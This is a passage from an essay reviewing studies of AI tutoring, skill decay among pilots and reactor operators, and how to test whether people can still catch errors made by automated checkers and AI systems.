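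Both chatbots helped while pupils had them. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, a working paper on the trial, reports that practice scores were 48 percent higher with GPT Base than without AI, and 127 percent higher with GPT Tutor. On the exam, compared with pupils who had practised without AI, those who had used GPT Base scored 17 percent lower and those who had used GPT Tutor scored about the same.

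The pupils without AI were in much the same position as people who haven't yet passed a competence gate. Withholding AI spared them the harm that the plain chatbot did, but the hint-giving tutor avoided that harm too. Hints weren't the only difference between the chatbots, though. The researchers also put the solution to each problem in GPT Tutor's instructions, so it probably made fewer mistakes than GPT Base.

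Pupils who used GPT Tutor scored much higher in practice, but this also didn't lead to a better exam result. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) suggests that they may have lost interest once they realised the tutor wouldn't give them the answers.

A much larger trial did find that AI improved learning. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) covered 7,200 students in 55 classes over three terms. The researchers asked teachers of statistics, data analysis and similar subjects to design AI tools for their own courses. They randomly chose which classes would get their tools immediately and which would wait a term, then compared how much each class's exam scores had changed from earlier years. The exams were mostly supervised and on paper, and none allowed AI.

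Scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations more in the classes with AI, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.59. For comparison, Li and colleagues cite a median gain of 0.10 in randomised trials of school programmes. The tools included practice tutors, coaches that answered questions with questions, and role-play with simulated clients. Most of the teachers used an attempt-first rule, which required students to attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before they saw an answer.

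This result seems to conflict with the idea that students must master a subject before any AI help is safe. But the trial was too small to show which tools worked, so the attempt-first rule may not explain the result. Students in the waiting classes could presumably still use ordinary chatbots at home, so the trial compared well-designed AI with whatever students did anyway, not with a ban. Limits on AI can also fail. One teacher rewrote a chatbot's instructions several times, and it still answered the discussion questions for students.

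AI tutors may teach as well as people do in some subjects. *StudentBench* (2026) compared them with human tutors for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school. The AI tutors planned the lessons, wrote the practice problems and talked students through them. Students learned about as much from either kind of tutor, within a margin of a quarter of a standard deviation. Withholding all AI help until students can do the work unaided would also withhold this teaching.

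A special tutor may be unnecessary if students can learn to use an ordinary chatbot well. *Beyond Access* (Amanlou, Amou-Jafari and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a four-week statistics course at the University of Tehran. One group had no chatbot, another used one freely, and a third used the same chatbot after training in how to ask for reasoning and hints rather than answers. On a final exam without AI, the trained students averaged 70 percent, while the other two groups each averaged 56 percent.

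Only 37 students stayed in the analysis, so a gap this large could easily be due to chance. The researchers also didn't assign the groups at random, and for the exam comparison they moved four students between the two chatbot groups according to how those students had actually used the chatbot. Students who follow good advice about studying may already be stronger students, so the result is weak evidence about whether the training itself helped.

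### What happens when AI gives the answer

Getting answers from AI for a few minutes can make people do worse once the AI is taken away. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three online experiments with 1,222 people in total, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. In each, a randomly chosen group had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already loaded with the problem and its solution, so they could get the answer just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems.

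People could skip any problem, and there was no penalty for skipping or for a wrong answer, so Liu and colleagues treated skipping as a sign that someone had given up.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved on the test: had AI / never had AI | Skipped on the test: had AI / never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% (not significant) |
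| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, but someone who couldn't do fractions could pass that check by copying from the AI. The researchers fixed this in the second experiment by testing everyone before the AI became available, and the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6.

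In the second experiment, 61 percent of the people with AI said they used it mainly to get answers. They solved 65 percent of the test problems, compared with 76 percent for those who asked for hints or clarification and 77 percent for people who never had AI. All these groups had done about equally well beforehand. People chose how to use the AI, as in Shen and Tamkin's trial with programmers, so these results don't prove that hints are harmless. But they fit the result from Turkey, where the researchers decided who got hints.

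The second and third experiments also show that a very easy entry test wouldn't protect people. Everyone in the analysis had first solved at least one simple fraction problem or one reading question unaided, and those who then had AI still did worse on the later test. A harder entry test might identify people whom AI wouldn't affect, but the experiments didn't include one.

It isn't clear how long the harm lasts, because participants were tested immediately after losing the AI. Some may simply have been annoyed at losing it. In the later experiments, the researchers tried to allow for this by also giving the other group a sidebar and then removing it, but that sidebar held only solutions they had already seen or general test tips, which are less annoying to lose than an AI that can answer every question.

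### When learners control the help

A three-month chess study gives a better idea of what happens over time. Stefanos Poulidis ran it with Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani, who also worked on the Turkish trial, and describes it in INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*. More than 200 students from chess clubs played training games against a computer. According to the study's *Research platform overview*, the software alerted every student when a position had one best move. A randomly chosen group also had a button that revealed the move.

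The students without the button improved by 64 percent, and those with it by 30 percent. Students with the button asked for help about five times per game in the first week and eleven times by the last. Hamsa Bastani told Knowledge at Wharton that these students said in interviews they knew this was bad for them, and that the gap between the two groups remained when the researchers tested them again weeks later.

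Both groups had AI, so the study doesn't show whether having none would have been better still. The button also changed two things at once, letting students choose when to get help and giving them a finished move instead of a warning. A button that gave only hints might have done less damage. Students with the button also played 24 percent fewer training games, so part of the gap may come from practising less. Many said using it made training less rewarding.

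Advanced players, like beginners, learned less when they had the help button. That is a problem for a competence gate, which gives people full help once they have shown enough skill, because the more skilled students were no better at deciding when to ask for it. The button reduced learning less for motivated students, but they also learned more without it. A defender of the gate could answer that every player was still trying to improve, whereas an employer may be content if staff keep the skill they have already shown. The study didn't measure whether players kept the skill they already had.

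The harm also depended on how hard the position was. Revealing a move did the most harm when the student could have found it with effort, and made little difference when the position was trivial or far too hard. If the same is true of programming, withholding help until learners can work unaided would often deny them help that does no harm. A beginner would learn little by struggling alone with a bug far beyond their ability. But a tutor that tried to help only with such bugs would have to judge what each learner could manage.

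Students also tend to switch limits off when they can. Kapoor, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations when using AI Teaching Assistants*, gave an introductory programming class a tutor that explained concepts but wouldn't write code. Students could remove that limit by pressing a "See Solution" button. Of the 885 students, 50 percent pressed it for at least one of three problems, and 14 percent pressed it for all three.

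Students who used the button on every problem averaged 66 in supervised exams, compared with 73 for those who never used it. Those who used it once or twice scored as well as those who never used it. Students in the bottom quarter of the class were twice as likely as those in the top quarter to use it every time. This doesn't show that the button lowered anyone's marks, since weaker students had more reason to press it. They also tended to work closer to the deadline, and many students blamed time pressure.

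Half is probably too high an estimate of how many students would normally do this. The teachers had demonstrated the button and said anyone was welcome to use it, the lab counted for very little, and some students were just curious. The larger concern is that, judging by who used the button most, an optional limit seems least likely to hold back the students who most need to practise. A strict limit can also fail, because students who find a tutor too restrictive can open ChatGPT instead. A competence gate would give them even more reason to do so.

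Another approach leaves the help unchanged and tries to change how people use it. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that learners delegate less of their thinking to an AI assistant when feedback makes them reflect on how they are learning. But reflection may not be enough, since the chess students already understood that they were relying on AI too much and kept doing it.

### Trying first and waiting first

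Some direct evidence supports requiring people to try a problem before they get help. *Math Education with Large Language Models* (Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 1,200 people practised maths problems and then took a test. Some tried each problem before seeing the answer, while others saw the answer first. Some also got an explanation from an AI model. A review, *LLMs4All* (2025), reports that people who got explanations did better on the test than people who saw only the correct answers, and that the gains were greatest among those who had tried each problem first.

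Making people wait for help is different from making them attempt the work first. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, gave 334 university students 25 minutes to study a chapter of an economics textbook. Some had an AI tutor from the start, some got it after ten minutes of reading, and some never had it. The researchers expected the ten-minute wait to help. But on a test taken without the book or the tutor, students who had the tutor throughout beat those with no tutor by 0.34 standard deviations, while those who had to wait did not do significantly better than those with no tutor.

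The difference between having the tutor throughout and having to wait was 0.21 standard deviations, which could be chance (p = 0.066). Students who waited also had ten minutes less with the tutor. They sent it a burst of long questions as soon as it appeared, whereas the others began gradually. Someone who had waited months to qualify for AI help might also start using it very heavily. The students who waited didn't have to solve a problem or write anything down in the first ten minutes, so the result is weak evidence against an attempt-first rule, but it is a reason to be wary of delays that give people nothing to work out.

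*Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) reports that in a course on mathematical proofs, students who were randomly given earlier access to AI support got higher homework marks while they had it. On a midterm exam without AI, they did no better or worse than students who got access later. So delaying AI in this course didn't produce the extra skill that withholding help is supposed to provide, although the exam may have missed a small difference.

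Whether it is better to start alone or with AI may depend on how much time people have. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) asked 393 people to read a set of conflicting documents and write an essay defending a decision. With 30 minutes, people who worked without a chatbot, either throughout or until the last 10 minutes, wrote better essays than those who had one from the start. People who had it from the start also remembered less of the documents. With only 10 minutes, those who had it from the start wrote better essays.

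Most of the essays were written with some AI help, so they don't measure unassisted skill. But the result suggests why an attempt-first rule might fail at work. A programmer with a deadline in an hour has a good reason to ask the assistant at once, and a manager who cares about the deadline has a good reason to allow it.

The harm from withholding AI also depends on how much the least skilled people would gain from it. In Fischer and colleagues' experiment, the tutor helped students who knew less at the start more than it helped the others. But *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) found that a standard chatbot gave people with very little prior knowledge no obvious advantage. They may not have known what to ask. Fischer and colleagues' tutor drew its answers from the course text, which could have made it easier for beginners to use. If that explains the difference, beginners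 would lose a lot if good tutors were withheld but little if ordinary chatbots were.

### Using AI only for what you can already do

The psychologist Daniel Willingham proposes that students use AI only for things they already know how to do well, a rule for schools that comes close to a competence gate. He argues that teachers set essays to give pupils practice in planning, arguing and revising, not because anyone needs the essays. If AI does any of that work, the pupil hands in a better essay but misses the practice.

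Willingham applies the rule to students' independent use of general chatbots, not to software built for teaching, so the trials of hint-giving tutors don't contradict it. A chatbot could in principle coach a beginner, but Willingham doubts this would happen often. Beginners don't know enough to ask good questions, and accepting a polished draft is much easier than asking for criticism and acting on it. The behavior of the chess students and the programmers who pressed "See Solution" largely fits this argument.

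Willingham also raises the objection that, under this rule, a fourteen-year-old who can write a decent paragraph would qualify to have AI write paragraphs, despite still having a lot to learn about writing them. Requiring students to do the task "well" sets a higher standard but doesn't solve the problem, because people keep improving long after they become competent. Willingham answers that the teacher should also ask whether the task is still part of what the student is meant to be learning. An engineering student can use a calculator because they gain nothing from doing long multiplication by hand, but a student on a writing course should keep writing.

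Willingham's version changes the competence gate considerably, because help would depend on what a person is there to learn as well as on what they can already do. Two equally skilled people could therefore get different amounts of help. A physics teacher might let students use AI to polish lab reports that an English teacher would make them write alone. At work, AI would be limited whenever a programmer is learning something new, which fits Shen and Tamkin's results. Somebody would also have to keep deciding what each person should be learning, which a test can't do.

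### Letting people use AI, then testing them

Another option is to allow AI from the start and then check that people understand the work. Sankaranarayanan made novices explain AI-written code before they used it, and Utah State University held weekly interviews.

*Test-Driven, AI-Assisted Learning* (2026) describes a course that replaces lectures with explanations from AI and gives students a graded closed-book test every week. The tests give students a reason to learn the material rather than just collect answers, and the testing effect should help them remember it. Without regular tests, students who study at their own pace may put work off or use the AI superficially.

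Researchers now face a similar rule. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, lets authors use AI for its 2027 edition but requires a video of an author explaining each paper. A video can show that the author understands the finished argument, but not that they could have found it themselves, and an author could rehearse the explanation. That may not matter for a conference, because readers mainly need someone who can answer for the proof. An employer who wants programmers to find faults in code they have never seen would need a more demanding test.

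Unlike withholding help, checking afterwards whether people can work unaided lets them have help while they learn, but it reveals failure late. A student who fails after relying on AI for a year may have to start again, whereas one who fails a weekly test has lost only a week.

Requiring people to pass a test before they move on can also make them practise more without making them learn more. Oreopoulos and colleagues studied this in Tennessee with more than 6,000 pupils aged about eleven to fourteen, who used maths software for one lesson. Half had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on, and the rest could move on more freely. Separately, half of the pupils had an AI tutor that gave hints and talked them through their mistakes, and the rest saw only worked solutions. All the pupils took a short test without AI about a week later.

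The three-in-a-row rule led pupils without the tutor to complete between four and five more questions in the first exercise and raised the share who got three in a row by 29 percentage points. A week later, these pupils did no better than those who had been free to move on. Some may have got three in a row by luck or because the questions were so similar. A gate with a short test would have the same weakness, since people could pass it without learning anything that lasts.

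The tutor seemed most useful when combined with the rule. Among pupils who had to get three answers right in a row, those with the tutor answered 40 percent of the later questions on the first exercise correctly, while those without it answered 37 percent correctly. That small gain could be due to chance (p = 0.065). The tutor also slowed pupils down, so they got through less of the lesson, but they were more likely to get the next question right after a mistake.

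### What the trials can't settle

No published trial appears to have compared withholding AI until people can do the work unaided with letting them use it after they attempt the work, or with giving them a tutor that offers hints. Oreopoulos and colleagues came closest, but their rule controlled when pupils could move to the next exercise, not when they could use AI. In the other trials, researchers withheld AI from a group whose members couldn't gain access by showing they could do the work.

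Those groups still give a rough idea of what to expect before people can do the work unaided. In Turkey, pupils without AI learned more than pupils with a plain chatbot but no more than pupils with an AI tutor that gave hints. In Li and colleagues' study, students did better with AI tools that mostly made them try first than with their usual courses. So there is little reason to think beginners need to go without AI altogether when a good AI tutor is available. The case for withholding it is stronger when the only alternative is an assistant that gives complete answers on request, which is what many programmers have at work.

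The trials can't show whether the prospect of getting AI would make people work harder to pass. When pupils in Tennessee had to earn the next exercise, they practised more but learned no more. However, another exercise is a weak reward, and a programmer who badly wants the assistant might study properly for the test. The trials also don't show whether the test would hold back the right people. The calculator experiment found that children with more knowledge could safely use the tool, but the chess study found no such protection for stronger players.

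A direct comparison would also have to include the people who never pass. Suppose researchers withheld AI help from one group until they passed an unaided test, and gave another group a tutor that offers hints. If the researchers then measured only the people who had earned full access, withholding help would look more effective than it is, because the results would leave out that group's weakest learners. If the pass rate were as low as it is for the Knowledge of London, the exam for the city's taxi drivers, the results could leave out most of the group.

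## Is passing one test enough, or must skill be shown again?

A test at the start of a career can't identify people who lose the skill later, as the experienced endoscopists in Poland may have done. Anyone who requires such a test therefore has to decide how long a pass lasts and what people must do to keep it.

### How fast unused skills fade

The meta-analysis *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) pooled 1,344 effects from 457 reports on skills with a physical component. People who stopped using a skill lost half of their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months, and half of their gains in speed after about 13 months. So a person who is out of practice may still work quickly while making more mistakes, which is a problem if their job is to catch errors.

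In the 2023 dissertation *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, Tatel writes that earlier reviews relied mostly on gaps of days or weeks between training and testing. Tatel also cites a study in which only 5 percent of medical students passed a first aid and life support test two years after qualifying in those skills.

The evidence doesn't establish one safe interval for retesting. How fast people lose a skill seems to depend on the type of task, its complexity and whether they occasionally get to perform it. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, which pooled 111 effects from research relevant to workplaces, found a moderate average loss but no clear linear relationship between that loss and the length of the gap before retesting.

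These figures may also be too optimistic for people who check AI. Tatel counted only skills that involve physical movement, and finding a fault in a program involves very little. According to Gan and Gan, a 1998 meta-analysis by Winfred Arthur and colleagues found that unused skills fade faster in mental tasks than in physical ones. But most of this research is about people who stopped doing a task altogether, whereas an overseer still looks at the work every day.

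### What airline pilots forget

Airline pilots are a closer match, because they stay in the cockpit and watch while the automation flies. Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 of them in a Boeing 747-400 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours, about three-quarters of them in aircraft with a computer that automatically follows the planned route.

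The pilots could still fly by hand with few serious errors, even without the display that tells a pilot how to steer, although only two said they ever practised that way.

The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate by radio beacons instead of the computer. All 16 had learned this in training, but none still practised it. They remembered how to work the equipment, and 15 of them tuned the beacon correctly. But seven were off by two nautical miles or more in judging where they had to break off the landing and climb away. Six then flew the wrong heading. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error.

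The researchers also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the system that warns pilots of failures. Nearly every pilot remarked that something was wrong, but many didn't look into it. When the altimeter failed, only 11 of the 16 compared it with the other altimeters in the cockpit, and 12 followed its false readings until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When the heading indicator failed, only nine identified the problem.

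Pilots' ability to diagnose a faulty instrument, the part of their job that most resembles overseeing AI, held up less well than their steering. Casner and colleagues describe a 1971 study with a similar result. In that study, Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots to proficiency and then kept them from flying for four months. The pilots kept most of their hand-eye skill, but they got much worse at recalling procedures, doing mental calculations and recognising abnormal situations.

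Casner and colleagues didn't test their pilots before their years of automated flying, so they couldn't measure how much skill anyone had lost. Forgetting is still the most likely explanation for the navigation errors, since every pilot reported considerable early training in that kind of navigation.

Pilots might keep some of their navigation skill by paying attention while the computer navigates. During the simulator flights, an experimenter asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that these pilots had fallen out of the habit of following the flight while the computer navigated. Being easily distracted might also be enough to explain the errors.

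### Rules for reactor operators and pilots

Operators of US nuclear power plants must work regular shifts and keep passing tests. *Subpart F—Licenses* of the Code of Federal Regulations requires an operator to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision, including a full tour of the plant, before returning. Every operator must also pass a yearly operating test, and a written examination as part of a retraining programme that repeats at least every two years.

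Shifts alone wouldn't prepare operators for emergencies, because nothing goes wrong on most shifts. Operators therefore rehearse rare events as part of the standard retraining programme, usually on a simulator. Every year they practise responding to a loss of coolant and a loss of electrical power, and every two years to an automatic control system malfunction that affects the nuclear reaction.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Pilot qualification* requires airline pilots to make three takeoffs and landings every 90 days, which they can do in an approved simulator. A pilot who misses the deadline must make three more while a check pilot watches, including a takeoff with a simulated engine failure, and the check pilot must certify that the pilot is proficient.

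This rule mostly covers the skill that pilots are least likely to lose. Pilots usually fly by hand only during takeoff and landing, according to guidance on manual flying from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Three landings show that a pilot can still land, but not that the pilot could diagnose a faulty altimeter, so airlines' other training and checks have to cover that.

Even practice on the right task may not help if it is too predictable. Seven of the pilots in the 747 simulator said their airline's refresher training at least sometimes included puzzling instrument readings, yet they handled the failures no better than the other pilots. Casner and colleagues suspect that airlines rehearse only a few familiar failures.

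Some evidence suggests that recent practice matters more than long experience. Gan and Gan cite a study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots, in which recent flying was a stronger predictor of how well they made a precise approach by hand than total flight experience or time since flight school. Pilots who fly more often may differ in other ways, but the result suggests that a test passed long ago is a poor guide to present skill.

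### Practice that nobody counted

In January 2013, the FAA encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards Associated With Increased Use of Flight Deck Automation* (2016) reported that the FAA had no way of determining how often pilots did so. FAA officials estimated that pilots used automation for 90 percent of flight time, but no industry-wide analysis supported this estimate.

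The auditors visited nine randomly chosen airlines. Only two had analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot, and two discouraged manual flying in normal conditions.

Asking pilots how often they fly by hand doesn't show whether they can still do it to the required standard. The audit describes a 2010 study of 30 experienced airline pilots, 80 percent of whom said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. Their average scores on the study's manoeuvres ranged from 2.4 to 3.2 out of 5, below the 4 that the FAA's standard required.

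Official tests can also miss a loss of skill if people are allowed to use the tool while taking them. One pilot who conducts evaluations for the FAA told the auditors that most pilots turn on the autopilot as soon as they can, to avoid making mistakes while being graded. A company that retests its programmers would have the same problem unless it turned off the code assistant.

The FAA has since published more detailed advice, *Flightpath Management* (2022), which airlines don't have to follow. It warns that pilots know many of the hand-flown test exercises so well that the results may not reflect their underlying skill, and recommends adding unexpected ones. It also advises against quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, unless scientific evidence supports the number.

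### Why a better checker can leave people less prepared

In an economic model published in September 2026, Gan and Gan explain why an organisation with a better automated checker maintains less human skill.

In the model, staff look for a particular kind of error with help from a checker that works 80 percent of the time. Staff lose 15 percent of their skill in each period. The organisation can replace the lost skill by training staff or by having them do some routine work by hand, and both cost money. It chooses whatever minimises the combined cost of maintaining skill and missing errors.

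Human skill and the checker both provide evidence about whether a piece of work contains an error. With a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, as in Gan and Gan's illustration, each extra piece of evidence helps less than the one before. Suppose the staff have one unit of skill on the model's scale, and the organisation could pay for a second. By Gan and Gan's formula, the second unit would raise the share of errors that staff catch:

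- from 30 to 44 percent with no checker
- from 59 to 68 percent with the weakest of the three checkers they consider
- from 99.4 to 99.6 percent with the strongest

The organisation with the strongest checker has little reason to pay for a second unit of skill, which costs the same in each case. The extra skill would be valuable if the checker failed, but a working checker has only a 3 percent chance of failing by the next period.

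The table shows what happens when each organisation's checker fails after working for a long time.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | When it first fails | After 5 periods | After 10 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Strongest | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

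These figures are simulated. The gap narrows because each organisation starts rebuilding skill as soon as its checker fails, but that doesn't help with errors that get through at the start.

The strongest checker is still the best on average. Over a long run of working and failed periods, the organisation that has it misses 8.8 percent of errors, compared with 15.0 percent for the organisation with the weakest. During failures, however, the organisation with the strongest checker misses more errors, 41.3 percent compared with 23.0 percent. Whether to require regular practice therefore depends on whether good average performance is enough or people must also be able to cope when the checker fails. In the illustration, requiring staff to be able to catch at least half of all errors whenever the checker is down would add about 15 percent to costs with the strongest checker and nothing with the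 other two.

The argument also assumes that the checker can substitute for human skill. Some tools instead make an expert's interpretation more valuable, and an organisation using one might want to train people more as the tool improves. The model covers only failures that people recognise. If an AI system starts making mistakes on unfamiliar work and nobody notices, those mistakes won't lead anyone to start retraining.

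### How much skill to hold in reserve

Retraining takes time, so people need more skill than the minimum when a failure begins. In Gan and Gan's example, a team needs a skill level of 1 to catch enough errors, loses 10 percent of its skill each period, and gets no benefit from new training until four periods after the checker fails.

A team that starts at exactly 1 is good enough on the first day. Its skill then falls to 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729 in the next three periods, all below the requirement. To still have 1 in the last of those periods, it has to start with:

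1 / 0.9³ = 1 / 0.729 ≈ 1.372

The team therefore needs about 37 percent more skill than the job requires. This reserve grows quickly as training takes longer to help. If training took six periods to help, the starting level would have to be 1 / 0.9⁵, or about 1.69. The team could start with less if it already had people in training who would qualify in time, if checking by hand during the failure kept its skills up, or if it could postpone the work.

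If a company sets the pass mark of a competence gate at the skill level a programmer needs on the job, someone who only just passes and then stops practising will soon fall below it. The company has to set the mark higher, retest often or make sure that people practise.

### Scoring a reviewer

Counting shifts or landings shows that people have practised, but not how many errors they would catch. The share of errors caught isn't enough either, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. Sensitivity, or d′, takes false alarms into account:

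d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of faulty work that the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound work that they flag. The function z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. It is 0 for 50 percent, 1.282 for 90 percent and −1.645 for 5 percent.

A reviewer who catches 50 percent of errors with 5 percent false alarms scores:

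d′ = 0 − (−1.645) = 1.645

One who catches 90 percent with the same rate of false alarms scores:

d′ = 1.282 − (−1.645) ≈ 2.93

A third reviewer might also catch 90 percent of errors but wrongly flag half of the sound work. That reviewer would score 1.28, lower than the one who catches half of the errors and rarely flags sound work.

Gan and Gan measure skill by squaring d′ and subtracting 0.25 to account for what people without the specialist training could detect. On that scale, the reviewer who catches 50 percent of the errors has a skill of 2.46, and the one who catches 90 percent has 8.31, about 3.4 times as much.

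A team can also catch more errors by becoming more suspicious. In the illustration, staff with the strongest checker catch 21.5 percent of errors when the checker first fails. If they accepted false alarms on 20 percent of sound work instead of 5 percent, they would catch 50.6 percent without being any more skilled. This may be sensible in an emergency, but if a retest didn't count false alarms, it would look like an improvement in skill.

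### Testing people with planted errors

Real errors may be too rare to test people on, and nobody knows about the ones that everyone missed. Gan and Gan suggest planting known errors in work that someone has already verified. A software company could take sound code changes, put a fault in half of them and ask a programmer to review them all with the automated checker off. The hit rate is the share of faults the programmer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound changes they flag.

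A reliable score takes many cases. If a reviewer's true d′ is 1.645, a test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases would measure it with a standard error of about 0.25, so scores from about 1.2 to 2.1 would be unsurprising. That is precise enough to distinguish this reviewer from one who catches 90 percent of errors. Adding sound cases improves precision most, because a reviewer with a 5 percent false-alarm rate would make only about five false alarms on this test. With 400 sound cases, the standard error falls to about 0.16.

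Detecting a gradual loss is harder. Suppose the reviewer who catches half the errors goes six periods without practice and loses 15 percent of their skill in each. Their d′ would fall from 1.65 to about 1.09, and they would catch only 29 percent of errors. Two tests with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases each would often fail to show a clear difference. With 400 sound cases in each test, the drop would show up about two times in three. Few employers would put every programmer through 500 cases twice a year. Gan and Gan suggest pooling results across people or leaving longer between tests. A company could then learn whether its team is losing skill, but not which programmers are.

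Planted errors measure only how well people find the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. If the checker fails because the work has changed, people will face unfamiliar cases that an old test didn't include. Each test therefore needs new cases that resemble the work people would face if the checker failed.

The same cases can reveal automation bias if people also review a comparable set with the checker on. In the model, the square of a person's d′ with the checker should equal the square of their unaided d′ plus the square of the checker's own. A lower d′ may mean that people are deferring to the checker when they should be using their own judgement, but it may also mean that they are finding the same errors as the checker.

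Gan and Gan propose combining such tests with the structure of the reactor rules. Reviewers would do a minimum amount of unaided checking, take regular tests without the tool, and return under supervision if they fell below the minimum.

By this standard, giving a junior programmer one small program with one planted fault is a very weak test. A programmer who finds only half of such faults would pass it half the time. The test includes no fault-free program, so it can't show how often the programmer would raise a false alarm. The programmer also knows there is a fault to find, whereas someone reviewing an AI assistant's work usually doesn't.

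## Does being able to do a task help a person check an AI doing it?

A test of unassisted skill is a good way to choose overseers only if the people who pass it also catch more of the AI's errors. A simple way to study this is to make a calculator give wrong answers and record who notices.

### Calculators that gave wrong answers

In *When calculators lie*, LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019) ran three experiments in which American undergraduates solved problems with an on-screen calculator. The calculator worked correctly on most problems but inflated the answers to two. One asked how old a grandmother born in 1942 was in 1994. The other asked what each credit hour cost a student who paid $6,766 for twelve. Some students saw these as word problems and others as plain arithmetic.

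The researchers counted a student as suspicious if they retyped the sum or gave the right answer instead of the one displayed. Hardly anyone retyped these sums when the calculator worked properly.

| Experiment | Added to the answer | Suspicious on the age problem | Suspicious on the tuition problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 15% | 21% (20 of 94 users) | 7% (8 of 109) |
| Second | 120% | 61% (53 of 87) | 15% (16 of 110) |
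| Third, with a reward for accuracy | 120% | 55% (53 of 96) | 30% (28 of 94) |

In the first experiment, the calculator gave the grandmother's age as 60 instead of 52. In the second, it gave 114, and about four in ten users still showed no suspicion. In the third, the best performers had a chance to win a $5 gift card. Students in that experiment scored higher on the maths questions than students in the second, but were not significantly more suspicious.

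Students also took a 28-question test of numeracy, meaning how well they understood and worked with numbers. In all three experiments, students with higher scores were more likely to be suspicious, and each extra correct answer raised the odds of suspicion by an estimated 13 to 27 percent. So skill helped, but students still missed many errors. The more numerate students were also no less likely to use the calculator, even for −9 × −7.

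The type of knowledge mattered too. The larger error made students more suspicious mainly when they saw the problems as stories. Those who saw 1,994 − 1,942 without a story were not significantly more suspicious of the answer 114 than of 60. Students probably noticed the error because they knew how long people live, knowledge that a subtraction test wouldn't measure.

### Tutors who distrusted good and bad advice alike

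People often use experience as a stand-in for skill when they choose overseers. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 non-tutors recruited online to judge whether a tutor had praised a pupil effectively, for example by crediting the pupil's effort instead of just saying "good job". After brief training, everyone judged some cases alone and others with advice from GPT-4. The researchers chose the cases so that the advice was right 80 percent of the time.

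With the AI's advice, the tutors were right on 70 to 73 percent of cases, depending on how the software presented it, and the others on 74 to 77 percent. Both groups would have done better by accepting every AI answer. The table shows the simplest version, in which people saw the AI's verdict without an explanation.

| Share of cases judged correctly | Tutors alone | Tutors with AI | Others alone | Others with AI |
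|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases where the AI's verdict was right | 75% | 79% | 78% | 87% |
| Cases where the AI's verdict was wrong | 48% | 34% | 46% | 25% |

The tutors rejected more of the AI's wrong verdicts than the others did, but also more of its right ones. We can compare the groups' sensitivity using d′, counting a rejected wrong verdict as a hit and a rejected right verdict as a false alarm. The averages in the table give a d′ of about 0.41 for the tutors and 0.42 for the others, so the tutors were more suspicious of the AI but no better at telling its good advice from its bad.

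Chen, summarizing the study in *When and How Does LLM Support Help Learning?*, calls this a paradox of expertise. But the tutors were no better than the others at doing the task unaided. They got 69.6 percent of cases right, compared with 71.4 percent for the others. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether unassisted skill helps people catch errors, though it does show that an employer can't assume an experienced person has that skill. Chen also compares people with the 88 percent that GPT-4 scored in earlier testing, which overstates how much human oversight reduced accuracy in the experiment.

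### Doctors who already had the right answer

A study of skin doctors tests this more directly because it recorded what each doctor could do alone. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 doctors to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. After answering each question, the doctors saw an AI system's answer and its cited sources, and could then change their own answers. They were right 70.8 percent of the time alone and 82.6 percent after seeing the AI's answers.

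The AI was wrong in 92 of the 736 cases. The doctor had been right alone in 48 of those, and 31 of the final answers were still right. In the other 44, the doctor had also been wrong alone, and the study's counts imply that none of the final answers was right. This is the best support here for the idea that unassisted skill helps people catch errors. The difference is unsurprising, since a doctor who was wrong alone would have had to reject both their own answer and the AI's. But it shows that an overseer offers little protection on a question they can't answer.

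The same figures also show the limits of requiring competence before allowing AI help. The doctors had just answered the question correctly without help, a stricter test than any employer would set, yet in 17 of 48 cases they switched to a wrong answer. Some of the correct answers may have been guesses, which a doctor would reasonably abandon.

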